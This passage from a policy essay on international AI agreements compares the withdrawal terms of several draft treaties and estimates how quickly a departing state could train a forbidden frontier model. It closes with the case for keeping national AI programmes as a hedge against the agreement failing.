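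A more important change is who supervises the exit. On the website, one international agency receives the notice, oversees the certification and approves where the chips go. In the paper, the members of an Executive Council share the oversight, and the Council approves where the chips go. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. If Japan left, those two countries would choose where its chips went. If China left, its main rival would be the only other member, and China could block decisions about its own exit because Article XV does not suspend a departing member's vote.

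### If a state refuses to disarm

A large member could give notice and let the inspectors stay, but hand over no chips. Article XV sets no timetable within the twelve months, so for much of the year the other members could not easily tell refusal from delay. They could raise a dispute under Article XI, which gives the accused state five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could demand hardware from the state, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

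But Article XII requires evidence for Protective Actions of activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of certain listed articles, and Article XV is not on the list. A state that kept its chips in monitored buildings, running permitted models, would have broken its promise to disarm without giving anyone direct evidence of an ASI project. The other members would have to treat its refusal to disarm as evidence, or wait until the notice period ended, when the state would still have its chips but would no longer have inspectors.

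Drafters could close this gap by making certification a condition of withdrawal. A state that refused to disarm would then remain a party, in breach of the agreement and still subject to inspection. However, this would give the certifying governments a veto over every exit, and a state determined to leave might expel the inspectors.

The other members' legal position weakens when the twelve months end. A treaty does not bind outsiders without their consent, and no provision in the MIRI draft holds a state that has left to its promise not to build ASI. Article XV only keeps such a state subject to Protective Actions, so other countries could try to stop it, but it would have no treaty duty to stop.

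The drafters could have included a survival clause like the one in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a member leaves. A similar clause in an AI agreement could extend the ban on frontier training beyond withdrawal, and each state would accept that longer obligation when it joined. Even without such a clause, a state that refused to disarm during the notice period would remain responsible for that breach under the general law of treaties. The other members could respond by restricting trade or freezing assets, but international law does not allow them to use force merely because a state has broken a treaty.

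Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify the use of force. It preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about how close an attack must be before a state may strike first, and a training run in a data centre is far from what people ordinarily mean by an armed attack. The members of an AI agreement cannot widen this right among themselves, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. They can promise not to regard one another's Protective Actions as aggression, as Article XII of the draft agreement provides, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left.

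Consent given in advance is also a weak legal basis for using force. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right of "action". Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted any use of force.

The Security Council offers the firmest basis, since its binding decisions apply to all UN members whatever treaties they have left. Scher and colleagues cite its sanctions on North Korea after the 2006 nuclear test, which rested on the Charter and did not depend on whether North Korea was still in the NPT. But the United States and China can both veto such decisions, so this route would fail if either of them withdrew, and those are the two cases that matter most to the agreement.

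Scher and colleagues also cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programs, but they are weak evidence of a legal right to do so. None of the targets could have retaliated as strongly as the United States or China could.

The notes to Article XV describe measures that would depend less on law. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so a departing state's hardware would stop working if the others withheld approval. Members could also place key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them. Scher and colleagues left these measures out to keep the draft's deterrents minimal. All three would work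 before or at the moment of departure, while the other members still had some control. They would also require each government to trust that its rivals would not use a kill switch in an unrelated dispute.

### Whether a superpower would sign

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader called its withdrawal terms underdeveloped and asked why any superpower would accept them, since it would be giving power to a body and could never take it back. The reader recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, although the American plan of 1946 would eventually have required the United States to give up its own bombs.

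Aaron Scher replied that negotiators would argue a great deal about the withdrawal terms, that his team had no particular expertise in them, and that he did not have much confidence in the specific terms proposed. But he thought the objection misjudged the alternatives. The draft assumes that at least some world leaders have become very worried about ASI and are already keeping AI hardware away from countries outside the agreement. A government could join and have chips to run existing models, or stay out and risk having no chips or having the coalition disrupt its AI projects. Scher therefore did not expect refusing to sign or withdrawing to look very attractive.

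The reply is persuasive for a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which would face an existing coalition and depends on others for advanced chips. It does less to explain why the United States and China would sign, since no coalition could deny them chips until they created it. They would accept the terms only if each feared ASI more than being unable to leave, and believed that the other did too. The reader pressed this point in a second message, asking how a president could persuade political and business backers to give up power permanently, and why Washington would not accuse Beijing of trying to slow the United States down.

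Another critic in the discussion had the opposite worry, that members would leave too easily. He had taken part in several war games in which such regimes often broke down, and he strongly favoured making them harder to leave. Tighter exit terms would make the agreement more durable once the superpowers had joined, but would also give each superpower another reason not to join.

Even governments that signed might never use the clause. A state that wanted to race would do better to cheat in secret or break out openly than to surrender its chips first. Lawful withdrawal might suit a small country that owned few chips and resented the cost of inspections, but it would pose little danger. The clause is therefore useful mainly as a warning that other governments will treat an exit with intact data centres as a threat. This could deter some departures and would make the rest harder to excuse.

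### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period than MIRI because he worries about a different danger. He considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training compute, which some other countries have not joined. He assumes that no party can switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.

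In Finke's representative case, the outside country already has enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so Finke sets the notice period at four months. A party that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the limit at about the time the outside country could start training.

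Finke's notice period must therefore be short enough for members to leave in time, whereas MIRI's must be long enough for inspectors to dismantle a country's AI industry. If MIRI's members faced the same outsider, they would remain bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened. MIRI's draft would require stopping the outsider, by force if necessary, while Finke's would release the members.

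The four-month figure depends on several assumptions, some of which Finke points out. If the parties could reliably monitor chips around the world, they would detect the outsider's effort earlier and could accept longer notice. If construction became faster, or the treaty limit were low enough for a small data centre to reach it, even four months could be too long. The calculation also assumes that a party notices the construction immediately and decides to leave the same day, which few governments could manage.

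The reasoning fits a monopoly less well. Under Finke's compute limit, the parties keep their own data centres and can begin larger training runs as soon as the notice period ends. The members of a monopoly might have no national program to restart. They would also have less need to leave, because the joint laboratory could respond to the outsider by training a larger model. A member would be more likely to leave over something inside the project, such as a lost vote or distrust of the host state.

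Such internal reasons also count against Finke's view that the agreement should have no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. A party might discover that another was cheating, or a new government might judge the risks and benefits of AI differently. Finke himself expects governments to change their assessments faster in AI than in other fields. His agreement partly addresses this by lasting only five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A dissatisfied government could therefore wait for the agreement to expire, although that would release its rivals too.

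Finke rates each possible condition for relaxing the limit, including the creation of a global AI project, on whether it tracks the real level of risk ("accuracy"), whether the parties could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether it has a good precedent. He rates a global project medium on accuracy, high on verification, and low on sovereignty and precedent. He gives nearly the same ratings to having no relaxation condition at all, but rates that option slightly better on precedent. He rates an extraordinary-events clause low on accuracy and verification, high on sovereignty, and medium on precedent.

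The accuracy rating is middling because a joint project would give its members the time and resources to work on safety but would not by itself make AI safe. The members would still have to decide when to go further. Finke also points out that if the parties could relax the limit only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out. If the higher limit depended on a member's continued participation, that member could presumably gain similar leverage by threatening to leave.

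### The drafts of 2023

The oldest of the four texts, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, follows the NPT more closely than MIRI's does. Miotti wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture. It would ban the development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation of those above 10²¹. Article XIII lets a party withdraw on the usual supreme-interests grounds. The party must send the UN Secretary-General a statement of the extraordinary events, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later.

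Miotti's draft would require parties to report where their large concentrations of chips are, but would let them keep the chips. A state would have to give up its largest models while it was a member, but could begin training replacements on the day its withdrawal notice expired. The treaty would enter into force once two states had ratified it, so one withdrawal could leave only one state bound by the treaty's ban.

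Under Miotti's draft, the parties would negotiate in good faith to create something like a joint research body. This agency would enforce the ban, study very powerful AI and possibly lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The draft does not link the agency to the exit clause, so a state could presumably help to run it for years, withdraw on six months' notice and use what its scientists had learned.

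Scholefield and colleagues describe another 2023 draft, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which gives the joint laboratory a larger role. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An open letter from the same year, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for a similar combination of compute thresholds, a "CERN for AI Safety" and a commission to monitor compliance.

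Bilge's upper threshold makes leaving more attractive because it limits the benefits of membership. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A laboratory that had to stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could offer its members little that companies had not already sold. A member with a strong AI industry would lose only modest benefits by leaving and could then try to build much more capable models. If a monopoly laboratory had no such limit, its models would keep improving and the benefits of staying would grow.

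### Forethought's treaty without an exit

Forethought's treaty would create a laboratory with a near-monopoly, but it has no terms for leaving, so the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties without an exit clause would apply. A departing government could point out that Forethought modelled the project on Intelsat, whose members had a right to withdraw. Its partners could reply that the drafters knew this and left the right out.

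The text also doesn't settle what happens in practice when a member leaves. Members may buy frontier chips, and a departing state would presumably lose that right but keep the chips it already owned. Members receive profits in proportion to their investment, but the treaty does not provide for buying out a state that leaves. Companies may hold equity without votes, so a departing state might argue that it could too. The project would own the models, but half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If one of those countries left, the project would own data centres in a non-member country, with no agreed right to keep using them.

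Forethought's treaty has an interim term instead of an exit clause. The members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A dissatisfied member could refuse to sign the new arrangements, much as a party to Finke's agreement could wait for it to expire. But Finke's agreement would expire five years after it began, regardless of progress in AI, while Forethought's interim term could last until five years after the project had built AGI. By then, a member that had closed its own program would have little prospect of catching up, and refusing to sign would give it little bargaining power.

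The members could add a withdrawal article earlier, but the treaty requires a two-thirds majority of votes for any amendment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block an amendment by itself. It would also host half the data centres, so it would need a formal right to leave less than any other member. The other founders would have to secure that right before they joined.

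## Breakout time: how soon a departing state could build frontier AI

Whatever the exit terms, the other members will want to know a departing state's breakout time, the time it would need to build what the treaty forbids. The term became widely known during negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, where physicists could calculate it fairly well. The calculation is rougher for AI, but existing data on chips and data centres are enough to show which preparations would take weeks and which would take years.

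### From uranium to AI

The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials had put the time at two or three months before the deal. To lengthen it, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges and to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The stock mattered because turning natural uranium into power-station fuel takes most of the work of making bomb material. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, and from those two figures an expert could estimate the breakout time. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded both, and by 2024 American officials spoke of one or two weeks. (These figures cover only the uranium. Building a working bomb would take longer.)

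AI has no material like uranium that inspectors could weigh. They can count chips to estimate how fast a state could train a model, but not to learn what it has already trained, because the same chips can run a hospital's AI or train a forbidden model. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as methods improve, whereas the quantity of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly known. A state that wants to match the world's best AI must catch up with competitors who keep advancing.

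Software is also easy to copy. If a spy steals the weights of a finished model, his government can skip the whole training run, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A good AI model can also help build a better one, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to speed up the centrifuges.

### A formula for breakout time

A state needs chips, power and buildings, staff, and methods before it can start a large training run. If it works on all of them at once, the slowest determines when training can begin:

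*breakout time = the longest of (chips, power and buildings, staff, methods) + training time*

Other governments care more about the warning margin, which is the time they have left after noticing the move and responding to it:

*warning margin = breakout time − (time to detect + time to respond)*

For example, suppose a state needs twelve months to build a data centre, during which it can finish all its other preparations, and then two months for training. Its breakout time is fourteen months. If the other governments notice after four months and need six more to respond, they have a margin of four months. If the state hides the construction until training starts, they notice after twelve months and finish responding in month eighteen, four months too late.

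The formula underestimates breakout time for two reasons. It doesn't account for preparations that have to happen in sequence. For example, workers can't install servers until the building is ready. It also counts only a single training run, leaving out the experiments and failures that usually come before it.

Detection is the hardest part of the margin to estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, mainly because of distributed training, in which several sites work on one model over a network. A government could hide a large run by spreading it over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would look unusual in satellite images. The first warning might then come when an inspector found that chips were missing.

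### Training time on national stocks of chips

Training time is the easiest part of breakout time to calculate. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this figure to convert other chips into H100-equivalents. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or working in slower number formats, so a safer estimate is a fifth of the peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

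Forethought's treaty would require a licence for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second with them. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.3 million seconds, or 27 days. The table shows the same calculation for other stocks of chips and for a run ten times as large.

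| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 27 days | 9 months |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 125 days | 3.4 years |
| Other G7 countries, October 2025 | 79,000 | 1 year | 10 years |
| United States, 2026 estimate | about 14 million | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| China, 2026 estimate, chips at home | about 1.8 million | 16 days | 5 months |
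| China, 2026 estimate, with chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 10 days | 3 months |
| Colossus 2, the largest single site | about 1.1 million | 26 days | 9 months |
| Huawei Horinger, a large Chinese site | 81,000 | 1 year | 10 years |

The October 2025 figures are far too low. They add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but a few months later Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million. The lower figures seem to cover only the data centres that researchers could identify, which leaves out much of the total. A Federal Reserve note (2026) says that such data on China cover only verified systems and give a lower bound.

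The best recent estimate of China's computing power, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total counts chips that China bought legally (about 460,000), smuggled (452,000), made itself (904,000) and rented in foreign data centres (about 1,026,000). A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same number.

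The American figure in the table is cruder. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Those shares imply about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China, and the Chinese figure is close to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China. The remaining 3.6 million or so are spread across all other countries. Some of those are in places like Malaysia, where foreign companies rent them, so the share of the other G7 countries is hard to tell. All these totals are out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip supplier shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

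The training times are minimums because they assume that a government puts every chip in the country on one run. In practice, most chips are used for other work, and Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's compute. If a government could take over a tenth of its country's chips, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about three weeks in the United States and five months in China. China would probably need longer, because its stock mixes many kinds of chips and, according to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

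The million chips that China rents abroad would help little in a breakout, because the host countries could cut off access the same day. A state that expects to leave an agreement someday therefore has a reason to buy chips and keep them at home, even if renting is cheaper.

Even with these corrections, training is a small part of breakout time for a state that already has the chips. A single site can now do what took the whole United States in the October 2025 figures. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. It also found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since 2024.

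### Buildings and power

Finke recommends a notice period based on a four-month construction record, probably that of Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in an empty Memphis factory in 2024. A departing state with suitable buildings and power lines might match that time, but one that had to build on empty land probably could not. Finke gives twelve months for the fastest planned site with a gigawatt of power.

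Newer data suggest one to two years is more typical. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China is no faster, at least at the site with the best public record, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks through satellite images. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Buildings on the campus have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and a similar one at Huawei's campus in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Epoch assumes it takes three months to fill a structurally complete building with servers.

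That last figure matters most for a state that closed its program but kept its data halls, cooling and power connections. Such a state could be operating again about three months after the chips arrived. Drafters who want a long breakout time therefore need rules about buildings and power as well as chips. Finke's choice of four months could be right for such a state but much too short for one that has to build from nothing.

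Scale adds to the difficulty. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, its computers use 170 megawatts, and it cost an estimated $6.4 billion. At the same power and cost per H100-equivalent, a copy of Colossus 2 built with Huawei's chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts and cost nearly $90 billion. China could afford that, but few other governments could, and no government could easily hide a project that large in one place.

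### Chips, and MIRI's decade

A state that has given up its chips must buy, smuggle or make new ones. Its prospects depend on who still makes chips and whether they will sell to it.

MIRI's draft treaty would let its members keep their chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that defied the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly, leaving the others little time to stop it. They estimate that if the world instead scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They still prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

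The decade is a judgement with no published calculation, but it seems reasonable for a world that has lost the whole chip industry, since chipmaking depends on machines and materials from many countries. It would not apply to a monopoly, because the joint laboratory would need a steady supply of new chips and the factories would keep running. A departing state could try to buy chips from the factories, smuggle chips out or, if the factories stood on its territory, take them over.

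American export controls on China suggest that an embargo can hold a very capable country's output of AI chips far below the leader's for years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

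But a state can break out without matching Nvidia. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's two main chips have given China about 700,000 H100-equivalents since early 2024, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in six weeks. Smuggling has added hundreds of thousands more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 through 2025, which is higher than ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate but well inside its range. Smuggled chips may be harder to use in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them. The embargo has slowed the growth of China's computing power, but a forbidden run is still possible.

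Countries that restrict chip exports can also decide to allow them again. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A breakout time that depends on an embargo can therefore shrink within months, for reasons unrelated to the AI agreement.

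### Staff and methods

Chips and buildings are useless without people who know how to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to such research. If a country closes its program, its researchers will move to the joint laboratory, go abroad or turn to other work, and their knowledge will go out of date. Most countries would have to bring back people who have built lives elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They take this as a sign that mid-sized countries could attract talent with a joint project. But a single state that had just broken with its partners would have much less to offer.

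The time needed to reassemble a good team is the least certain part of any estimate of breakout time, because hardly anyone has tried to do it. xAI and DeepSeek each built competitive models within about two years of their founding, but they could hire from a thriving industry. A state whose national labs had been closed for five years would find few people at home with recent experience, other than any who had worked at the joint laboratory.

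Secret methods have a similar effect. A departing state can read published research and study published models, but it has to rediscover whatever the leading developers keep secret. When several programs compete, methods spread because employees change jobs, companies publish and rivals imitate one another. A single well-guarded laboratory might leak less, though its member states would have their own people inside it.

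### What makes breakout faster over time

Better methods steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that this requirement has historically fallen by about a factor of three per year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ the year after. On a fixed stock of 79,000 H100-equivalents, training time would fall from a year to four months and then to six weeks.

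Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Negotiators would have time to lower a treaty's limits in response to steady improvement, but a jump could shorten every state's breakout time before they acted. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training.

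The threefold fall helps a state reach a fixed level of capability, but not catch a leader who uses the same improvements. Breakout therefore gets easier every year if the other members fear any model above a certain level of capability, but not if they mainly fear being overtaken.

A departing state can skip much of the work by starting from the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and training it further. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models generally lag the closed frontier by more than six months, though some lag by only about three months in certain capabilities. They expect the gap to widen because security agencies will press developers not to publish dangerous models. Under a worldwide monopoly, nobody could lawfully train new frontier models for publication, so the newest open one would date from before the ban unless the joint laboratory released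 its own. That model would fall further behind the laboratory's each year, but its capabilities would not decline, and a departing state could still build on it.

AI that does AI research could shorten breakout time the most, because it would replace some of the missing staff and find some of the missing methods. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies took this prospect seriously enough to call on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. A state that had kept only the right to run existing models might use them to restart its program, so breakout time depends on the level of AI that members may *use* as well as the level they may train.

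### The gap between the United States and China

The most important breakouts would involve the United States or China, so the gap between them matters. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also think that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

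A follower six months behind can take longer than six months to catch a leader who has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the follower's progress as the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader. The amount it learns is proportional to the gap between them, so it shrinks as the follower gets closer. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. It needs twelve months to catch up because it must do more and more of the work itself.

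The twelve months are an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses to set the model's other numbers. In Gan's model, breakout time falls while an agreement lasts, because both countries are supposed to freeze their capabilities but keep installing chips, with computing capacity doubling every six months. A follower that breaks out on the first day reaches the frozen frontier after twelve months. If it waits two years, it starts from the same capability level but needs only 5.74 months, because it has many more chips. A follower that has as many chips as the leader from the beginning needs 4.4 months.

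Gan also asks when the shrinking margin would undermine the agreement. The less time a country has to answer a secret advance, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter one, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth starting.

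These dates depend on invented costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. Gan's assumed chip growth is probably also too fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, a doubling every seven and a half months, and a treaty could slow growth further by limiting purchases. Still, it is hard to dispute that if members of an agreement keep installing chips, their breakout times will shorten every year, even if they all obey the rules.

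Under a monopoly, unlike in Gan's freeze, the joint laboratory would keep working, so a departing member would fall further behind the frontier each month. But it could also learn more from a laboratory that was still making discoveries.

### Estimates for four starting points

For a rough comparison, suppose that every state wants to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, that any treaty it has joined caps runs below that size, and that it can devote 500,000 H100-equivalents to the run. The run would then take 58 days. China has more than three times that many chips at home, and the United States has far more. Suppose also that other governments need six months to detect the move and respond.

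| Starting point | Slowest preparation | Breakout time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantled program | Buildings and chips: 12 to 24 months | 14 to 26 months, much longer under a strict embargo | 8 to 20 months or more |
| Chips kept only for running existing models | Staff and methods: 3 to 12 months | 5 to 14 months | From 1 month too late to 8 months |
| National laboratory held at a cap | Freeing chips and planning the run: 0 to 2 months | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months too late |
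| Uncapped national laboratory | None | None, as the work is lawful and under way | None |

The first row uses construction times from observed projects. The preparation times in the second and third rows are guesses, because no state has restarted a closed frontier program or broken a cap.

**A dismantled program.** The range assumes that the state can get chips while it builds. China probably could, if it had kept its chip factories. At Huawei's average production rate since early 2024, it would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in about a year and a half. A country without a chip industry would depend on sellers or smugglers and might need many years. If MIRI's exit clause worked as written, even China would have lost its chipmaking equipment, and the wait would be closer to MIRI's decade.

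A monopoly's members would probably keep chips only for running existing models. Inspectors could make these chips harder to use for training by limiting the connections between groups of them, as Scher and Thiergart favour. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. Such a group can send and receive text, but can't exchange the much larger amounts of data that efficient training across many groups requires. The limits work while inspectors are present, but a state that expelled them could rewire its data centres, probably within the three months that Epoch allows for fitting out an empty hall. It would then mainly need people and methods. If its researchers had spent the intervening years at the joint laboratory and came home, its breakout time could be at the short end of the range.

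A state with **a national laboratory held at a cap** has working teams, current methods and chips already wired for training. It can lawfully test its ideas in smaller runs and choose when to start the large one. Other governments that need six months to respond will be too late unless they detect the planning stage. A cap close to the dangerous level leaves even less time. In Gan's scenario, AI progress at full speed from automated coding to systems better than any human expert takes eighteen months, but the second half of that progress takes only the last three, so a laboratory that stopped halfway would be three months from such systems.

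**An uncapped national laboratory.** The useful measure here is how far the national laboratory trails the joint one, since breakout time has no meaning without a cap to break. China's laboratory might trail by six or seven months if the joint laboratory were at the American frontier, and a country whose own laboratory was ahead would have no gap to close. But a mid-sized country with an uncapped laboratory and only 79,000 H100-equivalents would need a year for the same run. Even after years in a monopoly, China could probably finish sooner than that, provided it had kept its data centres and could get its researchers back.

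## The national program as a hedge: what a state gives up by closing it

By the estimates above, a state that dismantled its frontier program would need one to two years or more to train a new frontier model, while one that kept a capped national laboratory would need a few months. A government that joins a monopoly gives up that head start in return for a share in the joint laboratory and some assurance that its rivals have closed their programs too. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on how badly the government would need its own program if the agreement failed.

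### The argument against dismantling

The case for keeping a national program has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agreement may fail, because it collapses or because another member cheats or seizes the laboratory.
2. A state that has closed its program cannot catch up in time.
3. Falling behind could be irreversible.
4. Nobody can credibly promise to rescue a state that has fallen behind.
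5. So a prudent state keeps some capacity of its own.

A critic can argue that national programs kept as a hedge against an agreement's failure help to cause that failure. If every member keeps a program ready, each sees the others preparing to leave and prepares harder itself. The NPT has lasted for more than half a century partly because most of its members never started a weapons program, which left their neighbours with less to fear. But no government can produce this result alone. If it closes its own program, it removes one reason for the others to leave, but they may have different reasons, such as a lost vote or a new president. Hedges can also steady an agreement, since a member gains less by breaking out if its rivals can follow quickly.

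The Soviet bomb casts doubt on the claim that a latecomer cannot catch up. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need ranged from 5 to 25 years, according to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, but it took four years from Hiroshima. In AI, Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. But all of these followers had programs. Soviet physicists worked on their bomb throughout the talks on banning it. Their success is evidence that a trailing program can catch up, which is a reason to keep one. Abecassis and colleagues also expect following to become more expensive, because the leaders can spend their profits on the next model while the followers' whole economies use worse AI.

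The claim that falling behind could be irreversible has the least evidence behind it. Goldstein and Salib warn that the runner-up in an AI race could face annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. Yet the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and gained no permanent dominance. Wu observes that the bomb was too destructive to be of much use in the political struggles of those years. It is plausible but unproven that AI is different because a leader could use it to speed up its own research. A cautious government may think that even a small chance of permanent subjection justifies a hedge. However, a government that fears an AI catastrophe can reason the same way about the small chance that somebody's hedge causes one.

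Many states already trust others to rescue them if their survival is threatened. Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) describes "insurance hedging", in which such allies keep a route to their own bomb in case the protector abandons them. They evidently consider the American promise good but not certain.

Britain had a worse experience with a joint project. During the war it merged much of its atomic work into the program of a close ally, the United States, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue afterwards. As Wu recounts, Truman told the British less than two years later, in April 1946, that the United States would share only basic scientific information, and a law Congress passed later that year prohibited the help Britain expected. Britain built its own bomb,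 which it first tested in 1952.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If a state insists on keeping its program, its rivals will probably keep theirs, and the state may fear their programs more than it values its own. The argument is therefore strongest for a state with one of the best programs and weakest for a state whose program could never catch the leaders.

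### Why a sincere promise may not last

The doubts about rescue are an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the costs. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to honour today's settlement once it is strong enough to demand a better one. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by Robert Powell, developed the idea and showed that the decisive factor is a large, rapid shift in power.

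For the same reason, a state may refuse to close its AI program. Suppose two countries, A and B, can share benefits from AI worth 100 a year. If they race, they waste 20 and get 40 each. If they build a joint laboratory and split the benefits evenly, they get 50 each. But the laboratory is in B, and A has to close its program. A year later, B could break the agreement and take 80, leaving A with 20. B may have been sincere when it promised an even split, but it would now gain 30 a year by breaking its promise, and A could do little to stop it. A sees this in advance and refuses to close its program, so both countries get 40.

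B could try to compensate A beforehand. But even if B gave A the entire 100 in the first year, A would be only 60 better off than in a race. That would offset three years of receiving 20 instead of 40, after which A would be worse off overall. B cannot solve this by promising further payments, because A would have no way to collect them.

The agreement could survive if the shift in power were smaller. If B could take only 55 by breaking it, A would be left with 45, which is still better than racing, so A would join. A can reduce the shift by keeping a modest national program as a hedge. The program need not match the joint laboratory, as long as it is good enough to limit what B could gain by cheating. But the hedge also makes A's own promises less believable, because it could help A break out. Drafters would have to find a level of capacity that protects each member without frightening the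 others, and there may be no such level for the United States and China.

### Hedges, violations and leverage

Nuclear weapons researchers have studied a similar choice for decades. They call a state "latent" if it has no bomb but could build one fairly quickly. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defines nuclear hedging as a strategy of keeping the option to build a bomb within several weeks to a few years. Japan is the usual example. It belongs to the NPT, admits inspectors, and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

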